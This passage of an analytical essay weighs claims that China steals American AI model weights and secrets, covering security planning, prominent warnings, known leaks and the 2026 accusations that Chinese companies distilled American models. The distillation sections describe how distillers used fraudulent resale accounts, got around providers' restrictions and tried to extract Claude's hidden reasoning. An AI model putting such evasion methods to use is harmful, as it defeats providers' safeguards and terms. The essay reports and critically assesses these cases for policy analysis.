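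The same fear could support the opposite policy. If China will steal whatever American companies build, each new American model strengthens China, which is a reason to slow down until the companies can protect their work. Schneier makes this point about worst cases in general. A nuclear power plant might melt down, but without it a country might run out of electricity. Deciding between two choices requires comparing the worst outcome of each and how likely those outcomes are.

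RAND's experts disagreed about whether the strictest security measures were worth the cost. Most on both sides accepted that strong security was needed and would be expensive, but they differed on whether a given company's secrets were valuable enough to justify it. Experts with intelligence backgrounds mostly considered advanced physical protection essential against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that it was necessary or worth the money.

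### Acting before there is proof

People who want stronger security can reasonably reply that proof may come too late. A company can't recall a file that a spy has copied, and it can't quickly build the defences that would have stopped the theft. Nevo writes that if American security depended tomorrow on protecting AI from hostile states, the country would be years away from being able to do it. The task force behind the *SL5 Standard* wants companies to start work now on secure buildings and hardware, so that by 2028 or 2029 they could put the highest level of protection in place within six months of deciding to.

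Preparing for an unlikely threat is like buying an option, because it pays off only if the threat arrives. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a leading state will make stealing a company's model weights a top priority within a few years. Suppose also that, if this happens, being unprepared would leave the company exposed for much longer and raise its chance of losing $10 billion by five percentage points. Preparing is then worth 0.20 × 0.05 × $10 billion, or $100 million, even though the state will probably never make the theft a priority.

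The same calculation doesn't justify putting every restriction in place today. Nevo argues that the country should develop the tools even if nobody deploys all of them immediately, and that having them doesn't in itself slow AI progress. The second claim is mostly right, although the engineers who build the tools could be doing other work, and a government that has paid for an expensive secure facility may feel pressure to use it.

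The urgency of acting also depends on how long the stolen file stays valuable. The case for acting early is much stronger for a model that could speed up AI research than for one that others will soon match.

Schneier thinks that anyone who proposes a change should have to justify it. That is fair, but keeping things as they are also carries risks. In *Worst-Case Scenarios*, Sunstein warns against both neglecting disasters and overreacting to them, and observes that people are far more likely to protect themselves when reminded of cases that went wrong. A vivid example can therefore be useful in a warning, as long as the speaker also gives the probability.

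### Keeping the two apart

Anyone who talks about AI theft can avoid most of this confusion by answering five questions. The answers below are invented.

| | Forecast | Planning assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Who? | One named foreign intelligence service | Any team of up to 1,000 experts with a state's support |
| What? | Copies the weights of the company's best model | Tries to copy the weights of the company's best model |
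| How likely? | 5 to 15 percent | No estimate; the design supposes that somebody tries |
| Over what period? | By the end of 2028 | For as long as the building is in use |
| On what evidence? | Two failed break-ins at the company, and the service's earlier thefts from chip makers | What such teams have done elsewhere, and the three years it takes to build the defences |

In a speech, a speaker might express the planning assumption this way: "We are building this to withstand a leading state's hackers. We don't know whether any will try, but if they do, it will be too late to start building." The speaker might express the forecast this way: "We think there is a 5 to 15 percent chance that this service will copy our best model by the end of 2028, mainly because it has already tried twice."

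## Warnings since 2023 that China will steal model weights and research secrets

Since 2023 several prominent people have predicted that a leading state's hackers will attack AI companies, which goes further than saying that companies should plan for such attacks. Some have claimed that China already has the most valuable American AI. But by early December 2026, no government, court or company appeared to have publicly documented a state's theft of a leading American model's weights. The record on theft of research secrets is more mixed.

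### The intelligence chiefs at Stanford

On 17 October 2023 five security chiefs from the "Five Eyes" countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) appeared in public together for the first time, hosted by the Hoover Institution at Stanford University. According to the transcript (Hoover Institution, 2023), the FBI's director, Christopher Wray, said the Chinese were "keenly interested in stealing our AI". Mike Burgess of Australia said China's theft of intellectual property and "acquisition of expertise" were unprecedented in human history.

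Wray described an interest in stealing AI, but gave no date and mentioned no theft from an AI company. One of the chiefs said that officials owed businesses concrete examples because "it's not enough to cry wolf", but his own example was about Canadian parts in Russian drones. An unnamed FBI official had gone further in a briefing that July, saying that China and other adversaries were already stealing American AI technology, according to VOA's *FBI warns about China theft of US AI technology* (2023).

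The chiefs do fairly well on Kaufmann's tests. Burgess admitted that all nations spy, so he didn't apply a double standard to spying itself. His historical comparison can't be checked, and another version of it was stronger. Semafor quoted him as describing the theft of "intellectual property and expertise", although a country can acquire expertise legally by hiring people. The Canadian director, David Vigneault, exaggerated more clearly. He said China had passed a law to force "any person of Chinese origin" anywhere to help its intelligence service, but China's 2017 intelligence law refers to organisations and citizens.

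All five men led agencies that exist partly to catch foreign spies, and they had come to launch security guidance for technology companies.

### Aschenbrenner's deadline

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the book-length essay *Situational Awareness* on 4 June 2024. He argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, might arrive by 2027. In the security chapter, *Lock Down the Labs*, he predicted that within 12 to 24 months, or by June 2026 at the latest, "we will leak key AGI breakthroughs to the CCP", the Chinese Communist Party.

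Aschenbrenner worried more about the theft of research secrets than of the weights of the time. He thought GPT-4's weights would do little for China without the method behind them. He estimated that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result to about a third each year. A country two years behind could therefore gain as much by stealing the methods as by acquiring ten times as many chips. For a country half a year behind, the same rate implies a gain equal to having 1.8 times as many chips.

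Most of his evidence was about weak security. He wrote that thousands of people across the companies knew the most important secrets and that the companies did almost no background checking. Google DeepMind, which he thought might have the best security, had rated itself at the lowest of five levels. This is good evidence that a thief could succeed, but weaker evidence that China would try. He was fairly restrained on that point, writing that the Chinese leadership probably hadn't yet grasped the importance of AGI and so wasn't making its most extreme efforts.

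Aschenbrenner also quoted the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who said that China was downloading all American AI research and code every night. Andreessen had introduced this as "my own assumption". Aschenbrenner cited one arrest, of a Google engineer, and described it as probably the tip of an iceberg. That treats a single known case as evidence of many hidden ones, a mild form of Kaufmann's double standard. He also took an alarming view of several loosely related questions, such as how soon AGI would arrive, how badly companies guarded their secrets and how fast China could build data centres.

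Lawfare noted that he was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on his thesis. Such a fund gains if people believe that AI will be enormously valuable, but less obviously if they believe that China will steal it. OpenAI had fired him, allegedly for leaking, after he criticised its security in an internal memo, so he had inside knowledge and a possible grievance.

The deadline has passed, and it is still hard to say whether he was right. He expected reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, to be part of the next breakthrough. In September 2024 OpenAI released its first model trained this way to reason through problems before answering. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a similar model and an account of its method in January 2025. China had the method within months, but DeepSeek might have worked it out independently or learned from OpenAI's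 outputs, and no public evidence shows that anyone stole it. It also won't be clear which methods are "key AGI breakthroughs" until somebody builds AGI.

### Gladstone AI's claim that the theft has happened

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) gives the most alarming warning. The brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris work at Gladstone AI, which advises the US government on AI security, according to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*. After interviewing more than 100 specialists, they wrote in April 2025 that all the leading American AI laboratories were "almost certainly CCP-penetrated". They also wrote that insiders had told them, in an investigation between 2022 and early 2024, that states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. They recommend assuming that China knows all the laboratories' algorithmic secrets.

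These are three different claims. A laboratory is penetrated if one employee passes on gossip, but that employee may never have access to the weights. The first claim has the best support. A former defence official with long experience in counterintelligence told the brothers that China had severely penetrated all the laboratories. A former senior intelligence official told them about secret cases in which China had obtained unpublished Google research. Both officials were in a position to know, though neither is named.

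The claim about weights has much weaker support. Harris and Harris repeat it without naming a model, date or company. One researcher told them, presumably as a guess, that spies were "probably" watching all the work at his company, and said people there joked about being "the leading Chinese AI lab" for that reason.

A former OpenAI researcher told the brothers about two specific flaws that together would have let somebody reach and remove the company's most valuable weights, and said that managers left both unfixed for months. Leaving them unfixed would be a serious failure, but it doesn't show that anyone exploited them. In a footnote, the brothers reason that if news of the flaws had reached them, China had probably heard it too. But the brothers heard it from a researcher who chose to confide in them, which China could not count on. In another footnote, they say they have "no specific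 information" about which Chinese companies have received the stolen secrets, then list companies that they think probably have.

This is the clearest double standard in any of the warnings. To show that the insiders' fears were justified, the brothers cite several public cases, including malicious emails to OpenAI's staff, the Google engineer and the theft of Microsoft's signing key. None of these involved model weights, and OpenAI said its defences had stopped the emails. The brothers also print an objection from a former OpenAI researcher, but he argues that the company's leaders know about the danger and don't care, and he too said he was guessing.

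Gladstone had a stake in the government taking AI security more seriously. Its report blacks out many passages and offers officials private briefings on matters it leaves out. The best evidence could be in the blacked-out passages, but the public can't count that evidence in the brothers' favor without seeing it.

The claim became firmer as others repeated it. An August 2025 article in War on the Rocks said that Gladstone's report "documents" Chinese intelligence capabilities that probably already gave access to model weights. The article also called the laboratories' security "swiss cheese", Andreessen's phrase in the passage that Aschenbrenner quoted. A reader of all these sources could easily mistake an assumption and some anonymous interviews for several independent findings.

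### A theft dated February 2027

AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 by a group of forecasters, gives the most exact date for a theft. In the scenario, China steals Agent-2, the best model of a fictional American company, in February 2027. The forecasters expected AI to bring great dangers and wanted people to prepare, so they had a reason to tell a memorable story.

*Security Forecast*, a supplement by Dean (2025), explains the reasoning, which drew partly on anonymous polls at AI security workshops. Those polls showed strong agreement that a state would steal a leading American model before 2030. People who attend such workshops know more about the subject than most, but are probably also more worried about it.

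Dean also assumed that about 0.5 percent of employees with access to important secrets were passing them to China, rising to 1 percent in 2026. He based the lower figure roughly on the number of spies among the most important staff of the Manhattan Project. If each of 1,000 employees independently had a 0.5 percent chance of being a spy, the company would have a less than 1 percent chance of having none. If the rate were a tenth as high, that chance would be about 61 percent. The estimated chance of having a spy therefore depends heavily on one historical case, in which several of the spies were communists who volunteered to help a wartime ally.

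The scenario depends on a chain of events, each of which has to happen roughly on time, and Dean gives no probability for the theft. Telling it as a story can make the whole chain seem more likely than it is. But the forecasters warned that their uncertainty grew substantially after 2026, and said that progress could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than in the story. Their forecast is also testable, because in the scenario the company notices the theft as it happens, and Dean expects the American government to know within a month. A claim that China has been stealing weights undetected for years can't be tested this way.

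As an earlier step, the forecasters expected China to start merging its AI companies into a single national project around the middle of 2026. There was no public sign of this by December.

### What American agencies said in 2026

The strongest official statement of 2026 was a joint advisory in September, in which the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models, "likely with Chinese government awareness". Distillation doesn't yield a model's weights, and the government could have known about it without ordering it.

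The difference was not clear from the headlines. Defense One titled its report *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (Kelley, 2026). The White House had made a similar accusation in April, which Axios reported as *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Someone who read only these headlines might think the government had confirmed what Aschenbrenner and Gladstone said.

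### The known cases

Research secrets and other valuable data have certainly got out, but the known culprits are not the ones in most of the warnings.

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and took details of how the company developed its technology, but didn't reach the systems where it built and kept its models. Toner, who was on OpenAI's board that year, counts the breach as a theft of algorithmic secrets. OpenAI told its staff in April 2023, but the public didn't learn of it until the *New York Times* reported it in July 2024. According to the newspaper, executives believed that the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, and they didn't inform the FBI. OpenAI may have been right about the hacker, but outsiders had no chance to check during those 15 months.

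Linwei Ding, the Google engineer, copied large amounts of confidential information in 2022 and 2023. He pasted text into a notes program and saved it as PDF files, which prosecutors said helped him avoid immediate detection. In January 2026 a jury found him guilty, making him the first person convicted on AI-related charges under the Economic Espionage Act. Aschenbrenner had described the stolen material as "key AI code", but Toner says much of it concerned Google's AI chips. Chip designs are of limited use to a thief without access to the most advanced factories, nearly all of which belong to the Taiwanese company TSMC.

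Ding was an employee who hoped to profit from his own company in China. The jury convicted him of economic espionage as well as theft of trade secrets, so it found that he intended his theft to benefit the Chinese government or knew that it would. Prosecutors didn't have to prove that the government had ordered the theft.

In April 2026 hackers stole four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American AI developers. Toner doesn't connect the hackers with any state. Four terabytes is roughly the size she gives for a leading model's weights, and thieves evidently can take that much data from a company in this industry, although a supplier may be easier to rob than a developer's best-guarded servers.

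Valuable files can also leak without espionage. In March 2023 somebody posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online after Meta shared them with researchers. Lohn mentions a leak of Anthropic's code in the spring of 2026 and assumes that Chinese readers read it closely.

No public evidence shows that Chinese intelligence officers carried out any of these thefts. The malicious emails to OpenAI's staff, which the company linked to a suspected Chinese group, come closest to a state operation, and they failed.

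### Which claims have come true

| Claim | When due | Main weakness on Kaufmann's tests | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China wants to steal American AI (Five Eyes chiefs) | No date | Few; some sweeping comparisons | Broadly confirmed, though mostly by indirect evidence |
| "Key AGI breakthroughs" will leak to China (Aschenbrenner) | June 2026 | More certain than the evidence allows | Impossible to check |
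| China has penetrated every leading laboratory (Gladstone) | Already true in 2025 | Double standard for evidence | Impossible to check publicly |
| States regularly steal leading weights (Gladstone's insiders) | Already true by early 2024 | Double standard for evidence | Impossible to check; no public case |
| China starts merging its AI companies (*AI 2027*) | Mid-2026 | A long chain of events | Apparently wrong |
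| China steals the best American model (*AI 2027*) | February 2027 | A long chain of events | Not yet due |
| Chinese companies copy American models through their outputs (NSA, CISA and FBI) | Already true in 2026 | Concerns distillation, so it says nothing about stolen weights | Partly supported by AI developers' own reports |

The most alarming claims are the ones nobody can check. They could still be true, since the lack of a public case is only weak evidence against a theft.

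### The case that the warnings were prudent

There was good evidence that the danger of theft in 2023 to 2025 was serious enough to justify acting early. That is enough to defend these warnings without showing that a theft has happened, since proof may come too late to act on.

The companies' security was weak. A hacker had read OpenAI's messages, and Ding had spent months removing files from a company with some of the best security in the industry. The Washington Times (2024) reported that Gladstone's first investigation found people experimenting with AI models on laptops without proper supervision.

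The companies' models and secrets were also becoming more valuable. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* argues that the models companies keep private are the most worth stealing. Lohn is more cautious about China's motives for theft but also thinks those motives are growing.

China had also stolen well-guarded technology before. A talk published as *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* gives the example of the F-35 fighter, whose intellectual property had cost the United States more than $50 billion. If China could get such plans despite the American military's efforts to protect them, a young company had little reason to feel safe.

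The warnings may have done some good. Harris and Harris write that most of the leading American laboratories improved their security somewhat after Gladstone's first report. Other things could explain the improvement, such as RAND's study of model weights and the news about OpenAI, but we would also expect it if the warning had worked.

### The case that they outran the evidence

The critics' best point is that all this supports only a warning that thefts could happen, while Aschenbrenner said they would happen and Gladstone's insiders said they were already happening: "States are regularly stealing the weights." More than two years after the insiders said this, the public still didn't know of one stolen model.

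American agencies have also been willing to accuse China in public. They described Volt Typhoon's break-ins in detail and named six companies over distillation. They would have good reasons to keep a theft of weights secret, such as protecting a source in China. But if such thefts happened regularly at several companies, it is a little surprising that no victim, indictment or leak has revealed one.

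China's progress is weak evidence of theft because it has other explanations. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, attributes much of it to Chinese companies publishing their models and building on one another's work. Harris and Harris themselves credit DeepSeek with three techniques that made its training more than ten times as efficient, and DeepSeek gave those techniques away. Toner told the Senate that it would be a mistake to make policy as if Chinese advances came only from theft. Chinese models still trail American ones, but that doesn't prove that China has stolen nothing, because a shortage of chips could keep it behind even with stolen secrets.

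The critics are right about the claims of completed theft, and the defenders are right that companies needed better security. But the need for security doesn't excuse exaggeration, which can harm people. Harris and Harris report that many researchers at American laboratories are Chinese nationals, and say that China also puts pressure on American citizens of Chinese origin. They acknowledge these researchers' contributions, but recommend intense vetting and a plan for dealing with those who don't pass. Some of that may be necessary if China has penetrated every laboratory, but if that claim rests largely on guesses, innocent people would lose their jobs because of it.

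A congressional committee could settle part of the argument without exposing any secrets. It could privately ask the intelligence agencies whether they know of any case in which a state stole a leading model's weights, then publish only the answer. A "no" would show that Gladstone's insiders either were mistaken or knew something the agencies didn't, though it wouldn't prove that no theft had happened.

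## The 2026 accusations that Chinese companies copied American models

Outsiders can't check whether China has stolen a leading model's weights. They know much more about distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, because an AI company may notice when a competitor asks its models millions of questions. In 2026 American developers, and later the American government, accused Chinese companies of distilling American models. Many officials and journalists called this theft, which made it easy to confuse with a break-in.

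### How a model learns from another model's answers

In 2015 researchers at Google described training a small "student" model to match the probabilities that a larger "teacher" model gave to each possible answer. Commercial AI services don't reveal enough for anyone to do this, so a company that wants to learn from a competitor's model mostly uses the text it writes:

1. The company writes a large number of questions that exercise the skills it wants, such as programming.
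2. It sends them to the teacher through customer accounts.
3. It collects the answers and throws out the bad ones.
4. It trains its own model to predict the remaining answers word by word, which adjusts that model's weights.
5. It usually then trains the model by trial and error on new problems, sometimes using the teacher to grade its attempts.

Developers routinely do this with their own models. Google, for example, makes its cheaper Gemini Flash models this way.

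None of these steps reveals the teacher's weights. Suppose a tiny model multiplies its input by two hidden numbers, 2 and 3. Anyone who asks it a few questions will learn that the answer is always six times the input, and can build a copy that multiplies by 1 and 6. The copy gives the same answers with different weights, and no further question could reveal the original ones. Even millions of questions cover only part of what a real model can do, so the student also imitates it imperfectly. Toner told the Senate that distillation can still let a developer speed up or skip some stages of training.

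### Sixteen million exchanges with Claude

Anthropic made the most detailed accusation on 23 February, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, but it said three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with the model.

| Company | Exchanges | What it wanted | How Anthropic identified it |
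|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions | Traced accounts to particular researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, computer vision and the use of software tools | Matched data about the requests to senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and the use of software tools | Matched the timing to the company's product plans |

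The companies used American models through services that resell access to them. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers. The figure of 24,000 accounts therefore reflects the size of the resale business more than the number of accounts the three companies set up themselves. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to it within 24 hours.

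OpenAI had made a similar complaint to a congressional committee that month. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, OpenAI said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect its models' answers automatically and found ways around its restrictions. Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to extract its model's reasoning. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes that Google did not explicitly say who was responsible, but later includes Google among the companies that blamed particular Chinese organisations "with high confidence".

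### From "based in China" to "cracking into" networks

On 23 April Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief science and technology adviser, sent a memo on distillation to the heads of government agencies. He wrote that foreign entities "principally based in China" were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models. He promised to share information with American companies and to explore ways to hold the foreign entities accountable.

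Some journalists overstated the accusation. Axios described the culprits as "China-backed", although a company can be based in a country without its government's support. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reported that foreigners were "cracking into the United States's networks" to extract models, which a reader would reasonably take to mean that they were stealing weights. Yet the same article reported Kratsios's view that the resulting models could not match the full capabilities of the originals, whereas a model copied from stolen weights would match them.

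In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory that went further than the memo. The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. They also wrote that distillation was "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy for developing AI.

These accusations combine three claims: that Chinese companies distilled American models, that distillation explains much of their success, and that it was theft on behalf of the Chinese state. The evidence differs greatly from one claim to the next.

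### The evidence that it happened

There is strong evidence that at least some Chinese companies distilled American models without permission. Anthropic says it received variations of the same prompt tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, which is stronger evidence than heavy use by one customer. Outsiders have to trust Anthropic's records, but OpenAI and Google reported similar activity on their own services, and Anthropic says other companies saw some of the same users.

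The models' own answers are weaker evidence. Sunny Cheung's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* describes a study led by Chinese academics in which Alibaba's Qwen-Max identified itself as Claude and DeepSeek-V3 named OpenAI as its creator. A model might well do this if it was trained on the answers of another company's chatbot, but also if it was trained on ordinary web pages, since people post a lot of chatbots' answers online.

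China's government rejects the accusations but does not clearly deny that the companies used distillation. Its foreign ministry called them "unfounded accusations or smears", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, reports that the commerce ministry called them groundless but also said that developers everywhere use distillation. Four of the accused companies did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

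The case against Moonshot's Kimi K3, a powerful model released in July, had less evidence behind it at first. The Trump administration accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (Axios, *White House draws new AI line on China*, 2026). Researchers quickly objected that there was no evidence (Shen, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, 2026). OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman would not confirm that Moonshot had distilled anything (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*). On 30 September, though, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

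### Dates that don't fit

The September advisory lists the models that each company supposedly used. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* highlighted how specific the advisory was, but some of those details can't be right as written.

The agencies wrote that "between late 2024 and mid-2025" DeepSeek distilled 12 American models to train its V3 and R1 models. DeepSeek released the original V3 in December 2024 and the original R1 in January 2025. At most three of the 12 were available by then: GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps whichever model the agencies meant by "GPT-4 Mini". Five of the others came out so late that only DeepSeek's later versions could have learned much from them:

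| American model | Public release | First DeepSeek version that could plausibly have used it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | V3.1 (21 August 2025) |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | V3.1 (21 August 2025) |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | V3.1-Terminus (22 September 2025) |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | V3.1-Terminus (22 September 2025) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | V3.2 (1 December 2025) |

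DeepSeek kept releasing versions of V3 until December 2025, so "V3" could have learned from GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, but not by mid-2025. The later versions of V3 also don't explain the claim about R1, whose last separate update, R1-0528, came out in May 2025, six days after Claude Sonnet 4 and before the other four models in the table. Most likely, the agencies meant the whole V3 family and ended the period too early.

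The claim about Kimi K3 is also doubtful. The agencies wrote that Moonshot had used "significant" data from Fable 5 to train it, but Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June and Kimi K3 was out by about 22 July. Nathan Lambert, who helped build open models at the Allen Institute for AI, wrote in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that Fable 5 probably came too late to matter as a teacher. Six weeks might be enough to add some data at the end of training, so the agencies could be partly right. Their list for Moonshot also includes GPT-oss-20b, which Moonshot could have used without false accounts because OpenAI lets anyone download it.

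The dates are among the few details in the advisory that outsiders can check, so these errors are a reason for caution about the parts that nobody outside the government can verify. The errors don't show that the distillation never happened.

### How much the copying helped

The agencies inferred from the "sheer scale" and sophistication of the distillation that it was the core of the companies' development. Toner had told the Senate in April that distillation was unlikely to be the main reason Chinese developers kept up with American ones, though she added that public information didn't show how large its role was. The agencies issued their advisory after she spoke, but they published no measurement of that role.

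Lambert made the best-known estimate in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. He assumed that each exchange with Claude contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, for a total of roughly 150 billion to 400 billion. His own team had used about 20 billion tokens of this kind of data to teach the model Olmo 3 by example. He concluded that Moonshot and MiniMax had taken enough to improve their models meaningfully, but that DeepSeek's share would have a negligible effect. He did not think distillation was crucial to the Chinese companies' abilities.

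CNAS uses the same estimate to argue that distillation is a serious threat. It says that even if the three companies had divided the tokens equally, each would have had "orders of magnitude" more than the 6.4 billion that DeepSeek used to teach R1 by example. An equal share would be 50 billion to 133 billion tokens, about 8 to 21 times as much, which is closer to one order of magnitude. The companies didn't share equally, though, and DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would come to only 1.5 billion to 3.75 billion tokens, less than the 6.4 billion used for R1.

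However, Anthropic could count only the requests it detected on its own service. DeepSeek might have taken far more from OpenAI, which had accused it separately. This also weakens an argument in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026), which points out that DeepSeek made the fewest exchanges with Claude but has some of China's most powerful models.

CNAS's other main argument is that skilled, competitive companies would be making "a remarkable strategic error" if distillation weren't paying off. That is a good reason to think distillation helps, but not that it is decisive, because it is cheap. At an assumed price of $15 per million tokens, 400 billion tokens would cost $6 million. Saving 5 percent of a $300 million training budget would be worth $15 million, so a company would have good reason to pay for the tokens even if it did the other 95 percent of the work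 itself.

CNAS also cites Chinese researchers who say their industry relies on shortcuts, and notes that China has fewer companies selling specialised training data. This is better evidence of dependence, though CNAS admits that nobody can measure that dependence precisely. To do so, an analyst would have to train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

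Lambert thinks the benefit is shrinking. Examples from a teacher are most useful when a model is starting to learn a new kind of task. After that, developers increasingly rely on reinforcement learning, which mostly uses the model's own attempts rather than a teacher's answers. The strongest model also isn't always the best teacher. Lambert has a stake in the debate, since his institute's models learned partly from other companies' models, but his reasoning is specific enough for other researchers to test. Even Sunny Cheung, who calls distillation "essential" to the rise of Chinese AI in the summary of his article, writes in the conclusion that its role is "not decisive".

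### Whether distillation is theft

Sokhansanj argues that American law mostly doesn't treat distillation as theft. Copyright might protect a model's software code, but distillation doesn't copy the code, and text written by an AI has no human author, which copyright requires. AI developers haven't claimed that distillation infringes their patents. A trade secret has to be secret, but any customer can read a model's ordinary answers.

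Distillers often break the terms of use they accept when they open an account. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that liability under the main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, depends on what people may access rather than why they access it. Breaking a service's terms is therefore not usually a crime under that law, though using false identities to get back in after a company has closed an account might be. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* said the companies distilled models "illegally", while the agencies wrote that the companies had violated terms of use.

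Sokhansanj's argument is weakest on hidden reasoning. Many American developers conceal the steps their models take to reach an answer, because those steps are so useful for training. He accepts that the case for trade secret theft would be stronger if distillers had obtained the hidden steps in full, but says there is no evidence that they have. Anthropic reported that Moonshot had tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning, and Lambert writes that distillers do get hidden reasoning out of these services. A court that saw proof of this might find that they had taken a trade secret. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek instead gave Claude a finished answer and asked it to imagine and write out the reasoning behind it. This produces new text, which may not match how the model reached the answer.

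Lambert objects to the word "attack" for a similar reason. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, he argues that the abuse is using false identities and bypassing safeguards, and that people should call it that.

### What "government awareness" means

The agencies claimed only that the Chinese government knew about the distillation, which is a much weaker claim than that the government directed it. American officials knew that American developers used distillation, and nobody would conclude that those officials directed it. The agencies also gave no public evidence of what Beijing knew.

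CNAS suggests that the three companies may have coordinated their campaigns, since they used similar methods. But Anthropic says all three used commercial services that resell access. Customers of the same kind of service would look alike even without coordinating.

Sunny Cheung found some evidence that the Chinese state is interested in distillation, in papers by researchers linked to the Chinese military. In one, the researchers used GPT-3.5 to train small models that summarise computer code. These papers show that military researchers use the technique, but not that anyone in the government told Moonshot or MiniMax to use it. Some are also less relevant than he implies. He cites one as an effort to hide distillation from detectors, but its title is about planting hidden flaws in federated learning, a way for many devices to train one model together.

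China's armed forces could still benefit even if they didn't order any copying. Just Security reports dozens of military contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models, which is a reason to care about the models' abilities regardless of where those abilities came from.

### Who gains from the accusation

The claim that distillation happened does well on Kaufmann's tests. The claim that distillation is the core of Chinese AI development is at least as strong as the strongest version Toner and Lambert would accept, and the claim of state-directed theft goes beyond the published evidence.

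Critics accuse American companies of a double standard. Elon Musk, whose company xAI was among the victims the agencies listed, testified in 2026 that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) points out that the American coding company Cursor built a model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. The Cursor comparison is weak because Moonshot had published Kimi K2.5 for others to build on, but the book comparison is stronger because the writers had not agreed to the copying. The best reply to the critics is that American developers are complaining about fraud and evasion as well as copying. China's government also applies a double standard, since it calls distillation normal but in July accused American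 companies of training their models on Chinese ones (Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026)).

The accusers have commercial interests too. Chinese models are often cheaper than American ones, and the Fudan article argues that American developers want the government to protect their investments. Just Security recommends restricting exports to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, then blocking them financially if they don't stop copying. These measures would also hurt the American companies' competitors. Kratsios has tried to separate the copying accusations from commercial competition by praising legitimate distillation and open models.

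Anthropic also supports limits on selling advanced chips to China, but its argument is close to circular because almost any rate of Chinese progress would support the policy. If Chinese companies fell behind, that would suggest the limits work, but Anthropic says their rapid progress doesn't show that the limits have failed, because it depends "in significant part" on American models. Anthropic adds that large-scale distillation takes advanced chips, so the limits also restrict copying. Lambert takes nearly the opposite view, that a company short of chips can make use of somebody else's chips by asking an American model for data.

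If American companies can shut distillers out, doing so could help settle the argument. Chinese models should then fall further behind and stay there if distillation is the core of Chinese AI development. Kevin Xu, a technology investor who writes the blog Interconnected, expects only a temporary setback for some Chinese companies.
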